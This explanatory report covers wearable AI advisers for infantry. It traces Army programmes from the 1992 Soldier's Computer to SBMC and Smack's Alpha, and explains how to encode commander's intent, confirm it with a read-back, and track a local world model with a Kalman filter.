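# Wearable AI assistants for soldiers: keeping a live model of the mission and giving advice that can be relied on

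## What a soldier's wearable assistant is meant to do, and what exists so far

A wearable cognitive assistant is a body-worn computer that senses the wearer's situation and offers timely guidance on the task. A soldier would wear the military version on the head, chest or wrist. It would keep its own picture of the mission, update it from sensors and other people's reports, and warn the wearer when something threatened the result the commander wants. As of late 2026, nobody has finished one. The US Army is testing headsets that do some of this, and several companies have announced plans for the rest.

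The US Army has tried to put computers on infantrymen since about 1990. A fair amount of what the new devices offer already worked to some extent in 1992, including a map with everyone's position on it, a camera picture inside the helmet and a field manual on the screen. Giving soldiers advice is a newer goal and is harder to achieve.

### Showing data, giving procedures, advising on the mission

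"AI for the soldier" covers at least three jobs, and it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on another. An invented example helps distinguish them. Eight soldiers are carrying medical supplies on foot to a village clinic that needs them by 18:00. The direct route crosses a river by a footbridge. At a track junction half an hour before the bridge, a second path leads to a ford.

A device that shows data puts the patrol, the bridge and the clinic on a map. If someone reports that floodwater has carried the bridge away, a symbol on the map changes. A member of the patrol then has to notice the change and work out why it matters.

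A device that gives procedures takes the wearer through the steps of a task in order, such as splinting an ankle or finding a fault in a radio. It needs the right manual and some way to detect which step the wearer has reached, but it doesn't need any information about the mission.

Advising on the mission requires much more. Suppose the patrol has an hour to spare. Turning off at the junction for the ford adds 40 minutes, so the supplies still arrive on time. If the patrol first walks to the missing bridge and back, it loses another hour and the supplies arrive 40 minutes late. The junction is the decision point, meaning the last place or time at which a choice between courses of action is still open. To be useful, the device has to connect a report about the bridge with the deadline at the clinic before the patrol passes the junction.

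Errors are also harder to catch in some of these jobs than in others. A soldier can often spot a wrong position on a map by looking up, and somebody can check a step in a procedure against the manual. Advice to leave the direct route depends on a report, an estimate of walking speed, a deadline and a judgement of what the deadline is for, and a wearer with perhaps a minute to spare can check hardly any of that. So a headset's good record in displaying maps gives a buyer little evidence that its advice is reliable.

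### Intent, and a model of the surroundings

Nobody can judge advice without knowing what the commander wants to achieve. Mission command means leading by stating intent and letting subordinates choose how to fulfil it. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates can act on when the plan no longer fits. For example, the patrol may be ordered to cross by the footbridge, but the commander's intent is for the clinic to be able to treat people tonight. A patrol leader who understands this will look for another way over the river if the footbridge is unusable, without having to ask.

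*The Hyper-Enabled Operator* (MacCalman, Grubb and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical reason for working this way. A decision should be made at the first level that has both the intent and the necessary information, and it is always easier to send intent down than to send information up. The commander can give the intent in a few sentences before the patrol leaves, but the state of the bridge keeps changing, and the patrol is nearest to it. This is the main argument for putting the computer on the soldier rather than at headquarters.

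This argument has a gap, though, because much of what the patrol needs, such as a drone's picture or a neighbouring unit's report, comes from elsewhere and also has to reach the patrol. MacCalman and colleagues accepted this, writing that neither an operator nor the equipment an operator can carry could observe and use all the relevant data alone.

The device can carry a local world model, which is its own stored estimate of where things are, what state they are in and how they are likely to change, limited to the area and hours that matter to the wearer. Where a map only marks a bridge, the model would record that a drone saw it standing at 09:00, that the river has risen since, and that the chance of finding it intact at 15:00 is, say, 70 per cent and falling. The model can be fairly small because nothing beyond a day's walk makes much difference to the patrol. It has to be stored on the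 device because soldiers often work with denied, degraded, intermittent or limited (DDIL) communications. A full adviser repeatedly compares this model with the intent and warns the wearer when the two no longer fit.

### Earlier attempts

In 1989, James Schoening, a research analyst at the US Army's Communications-Electronics Command, had the idea for a small computer with a radio link and a helmet-mounted display. *The Evolution of Army Wearable Computers* (Zieniewicz, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes its development partly first-hand, since two of the four writers helped to build it. The 1990 demonstrator weighed about 10 pounds and showed the soldier's position on a map. A redesigned version, the Soldier's Computer, went to Fort Benning in Georgia in the autumn of 1992 as part of a project to treat all of an infantryman's equipment as one system. It sent each soldier's position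 to a central station once a minute, captured still pictures, handled written reports and held reference pages, including first-aid procedures.

The system's builders reported that soldiers liked it, but it was heavy. The computer, radio and GPS unit weighed 18 pounds, the helmet with its display nearly 8, and the display's high-voltage supply another 15, for a total of about 41 pounds (19 kilograms). A pair of batteries ran the computer for three to five hours. Capturing and sending one picture could take 45 to 75 seconds, during which the soldier could do nothing else with the system. The developers had expected it to be bulky, according to Defense Media Network, and what they learned went into the Army's next two programmes, Land Warrior and Nett Warrior.

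Land Warrior began in 1993. In September 2000 a platoon of the 82nd Airborne Division used an early version in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. After a night parachute drop, the soldiers could see their own and each other's positions on a map, and Zieniewicz and colleagues report that everyone reached the assembly area in record time. But the batteries were too expensive and impractical, there were too many cables, and the equipment was not reliable enough. The next version allowed for a poor network by replacing a central server with more distributed software. Soldiers loaded maps from a laptop before the mission because the radio link could not comfortably carry them. When GPS failed, the system estimated position by working forward from the last known point (dead reckoning).

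By 2009 the Army had moved on to a Ground Soldier System, which Defense One's *Building smarter soldier sensor systems* (2009) called a follow-on of sorts to Land Warrior. By 2012 it had Nett Warrior, a networked display for leaders on foot. The U.S. Army's poster *Nett Warrior* (2012) listed a smaller combat load among the system's aims. Two decades of work had made the equipment lighter and better connected, but it still only displayed information.

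DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Squad X from at least 2017 until a last round of experiments in 2021. It tried to give a squad the sensors and electronic-warfare equipment that normally sit with larger units. Philip Root, who managed the programme, told Military Times that the early experiments gave the squad leader a menu of options. It turned out that squad leaders already understood the ground and their people well, so the experimenters switched to simpler help for lower-ranking soldiers. This was a sound or visual alert if a squad member had not checked an area for a while, or if the squad's drone had spotted movement.

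This comes from an interview, not a measured result, but it is a reason not to assume that the leader needs advice most. The alert about an unchecked area is also simple. It needs only a clock and a record of where the soldier has looked, and it doesn't depend on the squad's mission. Root's team also demonstrated software that the Army could add to its own headset, including a way to keep the display uncluttered by choosing what the wearer needed to see at a given moment.

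US Special Operations Command had meanwhile dropped TALOS, a powered suit, in favor of the "hyper-enabled operator". MacCalman and colleagues defined this as a special operations professional whose technology increases situational awareness, reduces cognitive load and speeds up decisions. C4ISRNet's *Making the Hyper Enabled Operator a reality* (2020) stressed that the concept had nothing to do with physical strength. But Breaking Defense's *SOCOM's Hyper Enabled Operator* (2020) still listed small knee and ankle exoskeletons, alongside cloud computing and a helmet display, so the concept's boundaries were evidently loose.

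MacCalman and colleagues wanted technology to push the time a soldier spends observing, orienting and deciding towards zero, and they argued that special forces must learn to manage the risk of giving up accuracy for quick decisions on incomplete information. That trade may be right against a fast opponent, but it is an awkward starting point for a device that gives advice, since a quick wrong warning at the track junction needlessly delays the patrol by 40 minutes. The researchers also say in the same article that careful experiments must establish whether any of their proposed tools speed up decisions.

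Special Operations Command seems to have moved away from the hyper-enabled operator idea without publicly cancelling it. In May 2023, according to SOF Week's *Joint Acquisition Task Force* (2023), the task force in charge was applying the idea to operators who work through partner forces. In 2026 Johnson, the command's acquisition executive, presented slides that list the same task force's focus as drones, autonomy and prototyping, but not the hyper-enabled operator.

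The Army's largest attempt was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset that gave some soldiers headaches and nausea in field tests. Microsoft led its development, and Anduril, a defence technology company, later took over the contract. *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025) reported in May 2025 that Anduril and Meta planned to build headsets together as part of that work.

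The design that puts advice at its centre comes from a student project. *The Ground Awareness Warfighting Decision System* (Gardner, Gerstein and colleagues, 2023), a capstone report at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets out requirements and a conceptual design for a decision aid for soldiers on foot in austere places. The system would analyse data partly on the soldier's body and partly with larger models higher up. It would send notifications and recommended courses of action, including routes, to a handheld device or a head-up display. It could also monitor the soldier's health and report it to the command.

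The team applied the concept to three ground scenarios and considered the ethics of introducing it. A concept like this can show which parts an adviser needs and how they would connect, but there was no system to make recommendations, so the team could not measure how often they would be right. Sending health data to the command also requires a working link at least some of the time.

### The position in late 2026

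Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), the successor to IVAS, is the Army's programme for a soldier-worn display and computer. Its three suppliers are a team led by Anduril, a start-up called Rivet, and Elbit America. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* reported that Elbit America joined the other two in March 2026.

Anduril, which has built the most, had made hundreds of first-phase systems by August 2026 and had recently tested equipment with the 75th Ranger Regiment, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*. The company plans to supply hundreds of second-phase prototypes, with a horizontal field of view almost 70 per cent wider than the first phase's, for tests that begin in early 2027. It expects that the Army may reduce the number of suppliers in 2028. For another variant, L3Harris planned to connect one of its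 existing night-vision goggles to Lattice, Anduril's networking software, in time for an Army exercise in summer 2026, according to Munoz's *L3Harris, Anduril to unveil SBMC prototype at Project Convergence*.

EagleEye is a family of headgear (a helmet, a visor and glasses) that Anduril has developed with its own money. VR & AR Wiki's *Anduril EagleEye* dates the announcement to 13 October 2025 and estimates the price at $25,000 to $40,000 a unit, though this estimate may be unreliable. EagleEye is hard to separate from the Army programme. The wiki lists SBMC as one of EagleEye's platforms, and Defense Daily's article on the programme's second phase includes a photograph of EagleEye.

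An Anduril video shows a small map in the corner of the view, a switch between low-light and thermal images, an overhead view from a drone, and markers that show where friendly troops are when something hides them. Road to VR asked the company whether it had filmed this through the headset, but had received no answer when it published *Anduril Shows First Look at Capabilities of 'EagleEye' Military XR Headset*. All of these functions display data. The markers are perhaps the most interesting, because to draw a soldier behind a wall the system must keep an estimate of where that soldier is, which is a small piece of a local world model.

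Rivet's Hard Spec is a pair of militarised smart glasses. Dave Marra, Rivet's chief executive, told Military Times that the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army and raised $55 million. The glasses were first meant to provide information for navigation and targeting. Marra now also describes them as a way to give trained people the correct procedure for technical work that they don't do every day and in which they could easily miss a step under stress. Rivet is adapting the technology for aircraft and vehicle maintenance and for aerospace manufacturing.

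That is a sensible use, and probably easier to get right than mission advice, because the manual supplies the standard. Marra's longer-term goal is for a soldier to tell a drone in ordinary speech to circle over a hill and send back video. In that case the soldier would be instructing the machine, so success would not show that the glasses give good advice.

Elbit America's $120.5 million contract is an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which lets the Pentagon buy prototypes outside its usual procurement rules. According to Taylor (2026), in *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*, the company plans to combine live feeds from several kinds of sensor with positioning and mission data in one view, and to let members of a unit share threat data. Booz Allen Hamilton, a technology contractor, will write software for the system, including AI to process the data.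 Elbit expected to deliver and test prototypes during 2026.

In its announcement, Elbit America (2026) goes further than the list, describing a battlefield on which soldiers "decide in milliseconds, and act with absolute certainty". An estimate of a bridge's condition from a six-hour-old drone report cannot be certain, and a device that hid the doubt would be worse than one that displayed it. Elbit also says it "fuses" sensor feeds. In engineering, sensor fusion means combining several uncertain measurements into one estimate with a stated uncertainty, which is more than showing several images in one eyepiece.

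Britain has a project with a similar starting point, the Ministry of Defence digital branch's Dismounted Situational Awareness project. Warrior Maven's *UK military moves beyond paper maps to digital networks* defines situational awareness as knowledge and understanding of the current situation that helps people assess operations and make decisions. On that definition, the system helps the soldier understand the current situation, but the soldier still has to work out what will go wrong in two hours.

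Smack Technologies, a start-up founded in 2024 by Marine special operations veterans, comes closest to promising an adviser. Its planned device, Alpha, is a flexible screen worn on the forearm. Chief executive Andy Markoff told Military Times that it replaces the whiteboard and grease pencil he used to wear there. He prefers the wrist to a headset partly because eyewear fogs in the jungle. He described the central idea as "essentially encoding commander's intent": the goal, what makes sense for the wider theatre, the constraints, and the agreements with neighbouring units. The screen would show information from sensors together with options for action.

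Alpha must also work with little or no connectivity. According to an August 2026 CNA report, Markoff expects that troops in a war against a comparable power will lack a constant link to operations centres, so they will have to make most tactical decisions before any data reaches the centre. This requirement conflicts with the promise to use reports from outside sensors, which stop arriving when the link is lost. Every option on the screen then depends on the intent, what the patrol can observe for itself, and an increasingly outdated model of everything else. How well Alpha copes with that will matter more than the shape of the screen. Markoff seems to agree at least that the screen is the lesser problem, and called the hardware the easy part and choosing what to tell the operator the difficult part.

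Smack raised $61 million in August 2026, partly for Alpha and partly for Omega, its planning software for command posts. Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026) puts the total raised at over $90 million. Alpha had been in development for only about four months when Markoff spoke to Military Times, and he projected a working prototype within a year and possible contracts within two. CNA gives a target of 10 to 20 prototype units within six months. The two timelines can both be true if the first units are screens without the finished software. Smack also announced two prototyping contracts in July 2026, one of them with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. These presumably concern Omega, since the company does not expect contracts for Alpha so soon.

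Smack's statements also differ on how much the device should decide. Markoff told Military Times that the goal is to give the operator enough information to make better decisions, not to have AI make them. In the press release, he says he wants the whole decision-making process to become more autonomous, with people removed from the parts where they add nothing. A buyer would need to know which approach Alpha takes, because a soldier has time to overrule bad advice but not a system that acts on its own conclusions.

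The table sorts the functions by how far each had come in late 2026.

| Function | Device | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Head-worn display and computer for field tests | Anduril's SBMC system | Built: hundreds of first-phase systems |
| Glasses for navigation and other soldier tasks | Rivet Hard Spec | Built: 70 prototypes delivered |
| Map, thermal and low-light views, drone picture, markers on friendly troops | EagleEye | Shown, in a company video |
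| Step-by-step procedures for technical work | Rivet Hard Spec | Announced: the chief executive has described it |
| Several sensor feeds, position and unit data in one view | Elbit America's SBMC system | Announced: prototypes due in 2026 |
| Spoken instructions to robots and drones | Rivet Hard Spec | Announced, as a longer-term goal |
| Options for action from encoded intent, with little or no network | Smack Alpha | Announced: working prototype projected for 2027 |

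## Stating the mission and the commander's intent so that a device can check them

A device can warn that a mission is in trouble only if somebody has given it a version of the mission that software can compare with events. Smack's plan to encode commander's intent needs such a version, and so would any other adviser. It usually has to be built from a single paragraph that a commander wrote for people and deliberately left partly open.

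### What an intent statement contains

The U.S. Army sets out its doctrine on commander's intent in *ADP 6-0*, a July 2019 manual that *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) still treats as current. Under this doctrine, an intent statement may cover the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation, including how it serves the next commander up. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to succeed, and they don't belong to any one unit. The end state is the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over.

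All of this should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember without the order. Army commanders write it personally, may choose their own format and, where possible, deliver it face to face so that people can ask questions. In the Marine Corps, the statement can also include the method by which the commander expects to reach the end state, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*. Software that looks for the Army's headings would have trouble with a Marine order.

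Real statements vary even more. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit where to go and what to do there. When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander answered, roughly, that if the battalion got its job wrong, the next unit could not get through. Unlike the written statement, this much shorter answer would help the battalion if something blocked its route.

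Commanders leave the method out of their intent because subordinates need the intent mainly when the method has stopped working, and detailed instructions are then the part most likely to be wrong. If their orders no longer fit and they cannot reach the commander, Army doctrine requires subordinates to depart from the orders while staying within the intent.

An order can leave too much open. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders little more than an objective, a direction and a time limit. At one point a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective, and Dayan later blamed the lack of a strong controlling hand. Matei and Reed describe intent as the guardrails for decentralised decisions, which is about right, but intent is written in prose. A short statement with almost no detail about method serves a person best, but it gives a computer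 very little to check.

### How often people act as the commander intended

People don't read intent perfectly, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to do so. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied how commanders convey intent to subordinates who have to adapt a plan on the spot. They reasoned that a plan written at a distance never covers everything that can happen locally, whether in armies, air traffic control or nuclear plants.

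Four US Army battalions took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order from it. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own company orders. Next, the researchers wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from completing their task, but they could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders compared the two.

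The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers (53 per cent) as matching their intent. Lawrence Shattuck then discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected action by luck. In the other three, the answer differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 of the 32 answers, or 34 per cent.

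Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, raised a good objection in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether an answer matched the action they had in mind. An answer can differ from that action and still be within the intent, and mission command is meant to allow this. On this reading, Shattuck was wrong to discount the three answers that were along the right lines, and some of the 15 rejected answers may have been acceptable too. Shattuck was still right to discount the three lucky matches, because a commander who is right by accident will probably be wrong next time. The sample is also small. Even if all 32 answers were independent, a true rate between about 36 and 69 per cent would be consistent with the 53 per cent.

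The reasons for failure are more useful to a designer than the exact rate. Company commanders who matched the intent generally started by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the intent statement. Those who missed the intent generally did not refer to the statement. Some kept to their assigned task even though a nearby event threatened the larger aim, and company and battalion commanders sometimes disagreed about what a term such as "delay" meant. Having worked longer for the same battalion commander did not obviously help, even though some company commanders had done so for only a week and others for 21 months.

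Stewart's review covers other attempts to measure the same thing. In a multinational headquarters exercise, more than 100 people judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. They were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The teams that worked closest to the commander did better, because they were better at spotting the false statements. Stewart suggests that orders concentrate on what the commander wants, so people must rely on unstated intent to recognise what the commander does not want. Participants from non-English-speaking countries scored lower but were just as confident. In a joint US-Singapore exercise, teams with more sophisticated command software did worse on a similar test than teams with basic tools.

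A device is even less able to infer unstated intent than a new company commander, who has at least had the same training as the superior. For example, no commander would think to write that medical supplies should stay dry, because any soldier would assume it. Whoever prepares the mission for the device therefore has to ask what must not happen, as well as what should.

### Converting the mission step by step

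A second patrol, with exact figures instead of the clinic patrol's rough ones, makes the conversion easier to follow. It leaves at 02:00, walks at 3 km/h and has to deliver medical supplies to an aid post 6 km away before 05:00. It must not enter a village near the route. The order directs it over a bridge 4 km from the start. A turn-off 2 km from the start leads to a ford, but that way adds 2 km to the journey.

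The first step is to separate the result from the way of achieving it. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for planning staffs, has officers list the specified tasks, which the order states, and the implied tasks, which the order omits but the unit must still do. They then mark as essential any task without which the mission fails. For this patrol, delivering the supplies is specified and essential. Crossing the river is implied and essential. Using the bridge is specified but not essential, because the patrol could use the ford instead.

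The device also needs a way to measure whether a goal has been met. It has a clock and an estimate of the wearer's position, so the easiest test is whether the wearer reaches the aid post before 05:00. But the wearer could arrive on time without the load, or with dressings that got soaked at the ford. Either a person reports the condition of the supplies to the device, or everyone has to accept that the device does not check it.

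Each deadline should come with a note on what happens if it is missed slightly. If a helicopter is due to collect the supplies at 05:00, arriving at 05:10 is a complete failure, but if a doctor hopes to start work at about that time, ten minutes hardly matter. Advice about a risky shortcut should depend on which case applies, and for this patrol the 05:00 deadline is firm.

The ban on entering the village is a constraint that must not be broken, so the software should discard every route through the village before it compares the others. If it instead treated entering the village as equivalent to a 30-minute delay, it would recommend going through whenever that saved more than 30 minutes. Someone also has to mark the edge of the village on the map and decide whether a track past the last houses counts as entering. The record of the ban should include the reason for it and who has the authority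 to lift it.

Assumptions are harder to find, because the people who make them often don't notice. The Army's staff guide offers a three-column drill for this. The first column holds a fact, assumption or constraint, the second holds why it matters, and the third holds what to do about it. In the guide's example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours, so the staff should ask for 400,000 more and set a limit on the advance in case the fuel doesn't come. For the patrol, the first column would hold the assumption that the bridge is standing. The second would hold the direct route's dependence on the bridge, and the third would hold the need to get news of it before the patrol passes the turn-off.

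The decision point works out to be the turn-off, at 02:40. By the bridge, the patrol walks 6 km and arrives at 04:00. By the ford, it walks 8 km and arrives at 04:40, which is still in time. If it reaches the bridge at 03:20 and finds it down, it gets back to the turn-off at 04:00, has another 6 km to walk by the ford, and arrives at 06:00, which is too late. A patrol that heard the news half a kilometre past the turn-off, at 02:50, could turn round and reach the aid post at almost exactly 05:00, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

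| Element | In the example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Supplies at the aid post, 6 km away, before 05:00 | The bridge route (arrival 04:00) and the ford route (04:40) both meet it |
| Constraint | The patrol does not enter the village | The device never proposes a route through it, however fast |
| Assumption | The bridge at 4 km is standing | If it is down, only the ford route meets the goal |
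| Assumption | The patrol averages 3 km/h | Below about 2.7 km/h, the ford route is too slow |
| Decision point | The turn-off at 2 km, reached at 02:40 | A patrol that finds the bridge down and walks back arrives at 06:00 |

The right-hand column holds the links, which the device needs because the effect of one entry can depend on another. At 2.5 km/h, for example, the patrol still arrives over the bridge at 04:24, with more than half an hour to spare, but by the ford it would not arrive until 05:12. A slow pace is therefore harmless while the bridge is standing, but it rules out the ford as a fallback if the bridge is down. A device that checked speed and bridge separately would miss this. With the links, it can compare events with the plan during the march and trace what each unexpected event affects.

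### Formal languages, templates and language models

There are at least three ways to turn the commander's paragraph into a table like this one. The oldest is to write the order in a formal language. US Army researchers developed Battle Management Language around 2000 so that commanders could give orders to simulated units in exercises without a person retyping them. It breaks an order into who does what, where, when and why, with a fixed vocabulary for each part. C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published in 2020, continues this work by letting command systems, simulations and robots exchange orders and reports in one format.

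A fixed vocabulary would have prevented the disagreement over "delay" in Shattuck's study, at least between two machines. Software can also reject an order that lacks a time or a place. The reason for a task is harder to encode. This works well when the reason is to make another task possible, because both tasks are in the order and one can refer to the other. A reason such as keeping the villagers' goodwill has no obvious field, so it tends to be entered as free text that the software stores but doesn't use. An order can also be valid C2SIM and still misstate what the commander wants, for example by making the bridge compulsory. Patrol leaders won't write structured code in the field, so a person or a program has to translate their orders.

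A hand-built template is simpler. The patrol leader fills in fields such as the goal, the deadline and the places to avoid, and the device reads them. Small units already use paper versions. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) recommends that leaders keep every part of the standard order in their template, even the parts they rarely need, so that any omission is deliberate. A device could enforce this by requiring the leader to fill in each field or mark it as not applicable.

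Perez also shows that leaders may have only one or two hours to plan after a change of orders, while short of sleep and without a full picture of the enemy. A long form would use up much of that time, and people in a hurry fill in forms badly. The form's fields also fix in advance what the device can take into account. If no field covers the condition of the load, the device will not consider wet dressings.

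Language models could reduce the work, because they accept ordinary speech and can draft the structure. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes fictional officers who state objectives, set limits such as a minimum and maximum height above mountains, and correct a draft plan by telling the software to approach from the other side. The paper presents a vision and provides no evidence that this works, but it does show that plain language can express each kind of entry in the table.

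The main recent trial of this approach was of COA-GPT (Course Of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer), software that planners use to generate and compare courses of action. The Army tried it at Project Convergence, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the software builds on more than four years of work and could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. COA-GPT is for planners, so running it on a wearable device would be a new use.

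Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle when soldiers and systems are spread out. The laboratory and a company called Hyssos Tech are addressing this by letting leaders at several levels direct the software in various ways, including by drawing on a shared map. This would suit the ban on entering the village, because a line round the houses defines what counts as entering better than a sentence does. Someone still has to tell the software what the line means, since it could also mark a place to search.

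The announcement describes the software's aims and design but gives no test results. It doesn't report how often the software's reading of an order agreed with the commander's, so we can't compare it with Shattuck's 53 per cent. Until someone measures that agreement, COA-GPT is evidence only that the Army considers the problem important and unsolved, and that soldiers are helping to work on it.

If an order lacks a deadline, a form will have a visible gap, but a language model may fill it with a plausible time. A model may also leave out something that matters later. Matei and Reed want AI to distil orders into only what a unit at the front needs. A good summary of the patrol's order might well drop the village because it isn't on the planned route, but the ban becomes important when the patrol leaves that route.

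The three methods can work together. A language model could turn the spoken order into a draft, a short template could show which fields the draft fills and which words in the order each entry came from, and a format like C2SIM could carry the result to other systems. Ordinary software would then do the route arithmetic, since using a language model there would only add a chance of error. The model would finish its work before the patrol left, while a person still had time to correct any mistakes.

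### When following the plan defeats its purpose

Suppose the person preparing the device enters the order literally, so that crossing by the bridge becomes a constraint. At 02:30 a report arrives that the bridge is down. The software finds no route that satisfies every entry and reports that the mission has failed. A patrol leader who understood the purpose would take the ford and arrive at 04:40. Some of Shattuck's company commanders also took their orders too literally and kept to their assigned task after it had stopped serving the larger aim.

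A careless correction creates the opposite problem. If the designer ranks the goal above everything else in the order, the device will propose going through the village if that is the only way to arrive before 05:00. Suppose the ford is flooded too, and a second bridge stands in the middle of the village. The patrol can now meet the deadline only by breaking the ban on entering the village. The commander would gladly have given up the first bridge, which was only a means, but the ban may protect something the commander values more than this delivery. "Cross by the bridge" and "do not enter the village" are both short instructions, and a program can't determine from the wording which one the patrol may disregard.

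The reason for an instruction usually settles whether it still applies. Army doctrine already asks commanders to give a purpose with each key task, and doing the same for constraints would help. If the ban comes from an agreement with the village elders, it still applies at 04:00. If it was made because another unit was due to be there until 03:00, it may have lapsed, but the device should still not lift it. The device should report that no permitted route meets the deadline, show which entry causes the conflict, and leave the patrol leader to call the commander or accept a late arrival.

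Under doctrine, the patrol leader also considers whether acting alone would disrupt the coordination of the wider operation. For example, another unit may be relying on the ford at 03:30. The device cannot include the other unit's plan in its advice unless somebody has entered it, and the patrol's own order may not mention it.

### Why the commander should confirm a read-back

Armies already have a way to catch misunderstandings before they cause harm. Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said*, by a former battalion commander who led 850 soldiers in Iraq, links commander's intent with two other techniques, the confirmation brief and the backbrief. In these, subordinates tell the commander what they have understood and how they plan to carry out the order. The staff guide suggests a quick confirmation brief within ten minutes of receiving an order.

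Such an answer is useful when it shows that whoever gives it has understood the intent. On 4 April 1864, General Ulysses Grant wrote to General William Sherman with the result he wanted from the coming campaign, left the method open and asked for a plan. Parts of Sherman's reply, sent six days later, echoed Grant's phrases, which he could have done without understanding them. But Sherman also wrote that the opposing army had to be kept so busy that it could not send troops against Grant's other forces. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how the parts of the campaign fitted together.

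A device should meet the same standard. It should show the commander what it would advise in situations that the order does not cover, because a commander who is shown only their own sentence will agree with it and learn nothing. Shattuck's two situation reports can serve as a template. For the patrol, the device might show that it would advise the ford if the bridge were down, and that if both crossings were closed it would report a late arrival and not propose the village. It could add a case in which things go well, such as reaching the aid post an hour early with nobody there to take the supplies. If the commander would want something else in any of these cases, an entry in the table is wrong or missing. Going through two or three cases would take a few minutes.

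The commander who gave the order should confirm the device's reading of it, not only the soldier who wears the device. In an Australian Army experiment that Stewart describes, three subordinate commanders agreed closely about how to respond to an event, but all three differed from their superior. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but the result shows how a patrol leader could approve a wrong reading in good faith because he had misread the order in the same way.

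This takes time, which conflicts with the promise of plans in seconds. McDowell and colleagues, who work on the same problem as the COA-GPT team, argue that commanders and staffs repeat things, restate them and talk them through because that is how a large organisation reaches a shared understanding. They warn that new technology is often aimed at replacing these habits. If software drafts the mission table in five seconds, the time saved is best spent on a longer discussion of whether the table is right. The device should store the agreed table with a record of who confirmed it and when, because intent can go out of date after the patrol has lost contact.

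## Building the local world model and updating it from sensors

Once the commander has confirmed the mission table, the device has to check whether the table's entries still hold. The table for the patrol to the aid post includes the assumptions that the bridge is standing and that the soldiers average 3 km/h. The device tracks both in its local world model, which is loaded before departure, and corrects the model as sensor readings and reports come in.

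### What the model holds

The model needs the wearer's position, the terrain, any people and objects that could affect the march, and the state of every assumption in the mission table. Planners can load most of the terrain in advance. In *Predicting Mission Outcomes with Warfighter Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence*, Burnett, Mathey and colleagues (2025) propose scanning the area from a drone with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and building a three-dimensional model for comparing routes. They work for Booz Allen Hamilton, the contractor that is writing software for Elbit's headset. They point out that satellite maps can be out of date. A drone scan also goes out of date, especially at the river, which changes faster than the rest of the terrain.

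Every entry needs a time, a source and an uncertainty. Part of the patrol's model might look like this at 02:20, twenty minutes into the march:

| Entry | Best estimate | Uncertainty | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer's position | 1,000 m along the track | ± 20 m | 02:20 | Step sensor |
| Pace | 3.0 km/h | ± 0.1 km/h | 02:20 | Step sensor |
| Bridge | Standing | 10 per cent chance that it is down | 18:00 | Drone picture and river level |
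| Ford | Passable | 5 per cent chance that it is not | 21:00 | Neighbouring patrol |
| Edge of the village | A line on the map | ± 5 m | Previous day | Patrol leader, from the drone scan |

The ± figures are standard deviations. The true value should lie within one standard deviation of the stated value about two times in three, and within two about 19 times in 20.

The uncertainty can change the advice even when the best estimate stays the same. The ford route needs a pace of about 2.7 km/h. At 3.0 ± 0.1 km/h, the ford is a sound fallback. If the pace were 3.0 ± 0.4 km/h, the patrol would have about a one-in-five chance of being too slow for it. The device uses the time of an old report to decide how far to lower its confidence in it. The source lets the wearer judge a report and lets the software detect when the same report arrives twice.

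### Predict, measure, correct

Most devices that track a position use some version of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The software predicts the wearer's present position from the last one and the steps taken since, and it increases the uncertainty because it measures steps imperfectly. When a measurement arrives, such as a camera's sighting of a landmark on the map, the software moves its prediction part of the way towards the measurement. It moves further if the prediction was less certain than the measurement. The software then repeats the cycle from the updated position.

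Suppose the step sensor drifts by 2 per cent of the distance walked. After it has counted 2,000 m, the position is uncertain by 40 m. The camera then recognises a stone water tank that the map places 1,950 m along the track, giving a position fix that is uncertain by 10 m. The filter works with variances, the squares of these uncertainties, which are 1,600 m² for the prediction and 100 m² for the fix.

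Share of the gap to close (the gain) = 1,600 / (1,600 + 100) = 0.941

New position = 2,000 + 0.941 × (1,950 − 2,000) = 1,953 m

New variance = (1 − 0.941) × 1,600 = 94, which is an uncertainty of 9.7 m

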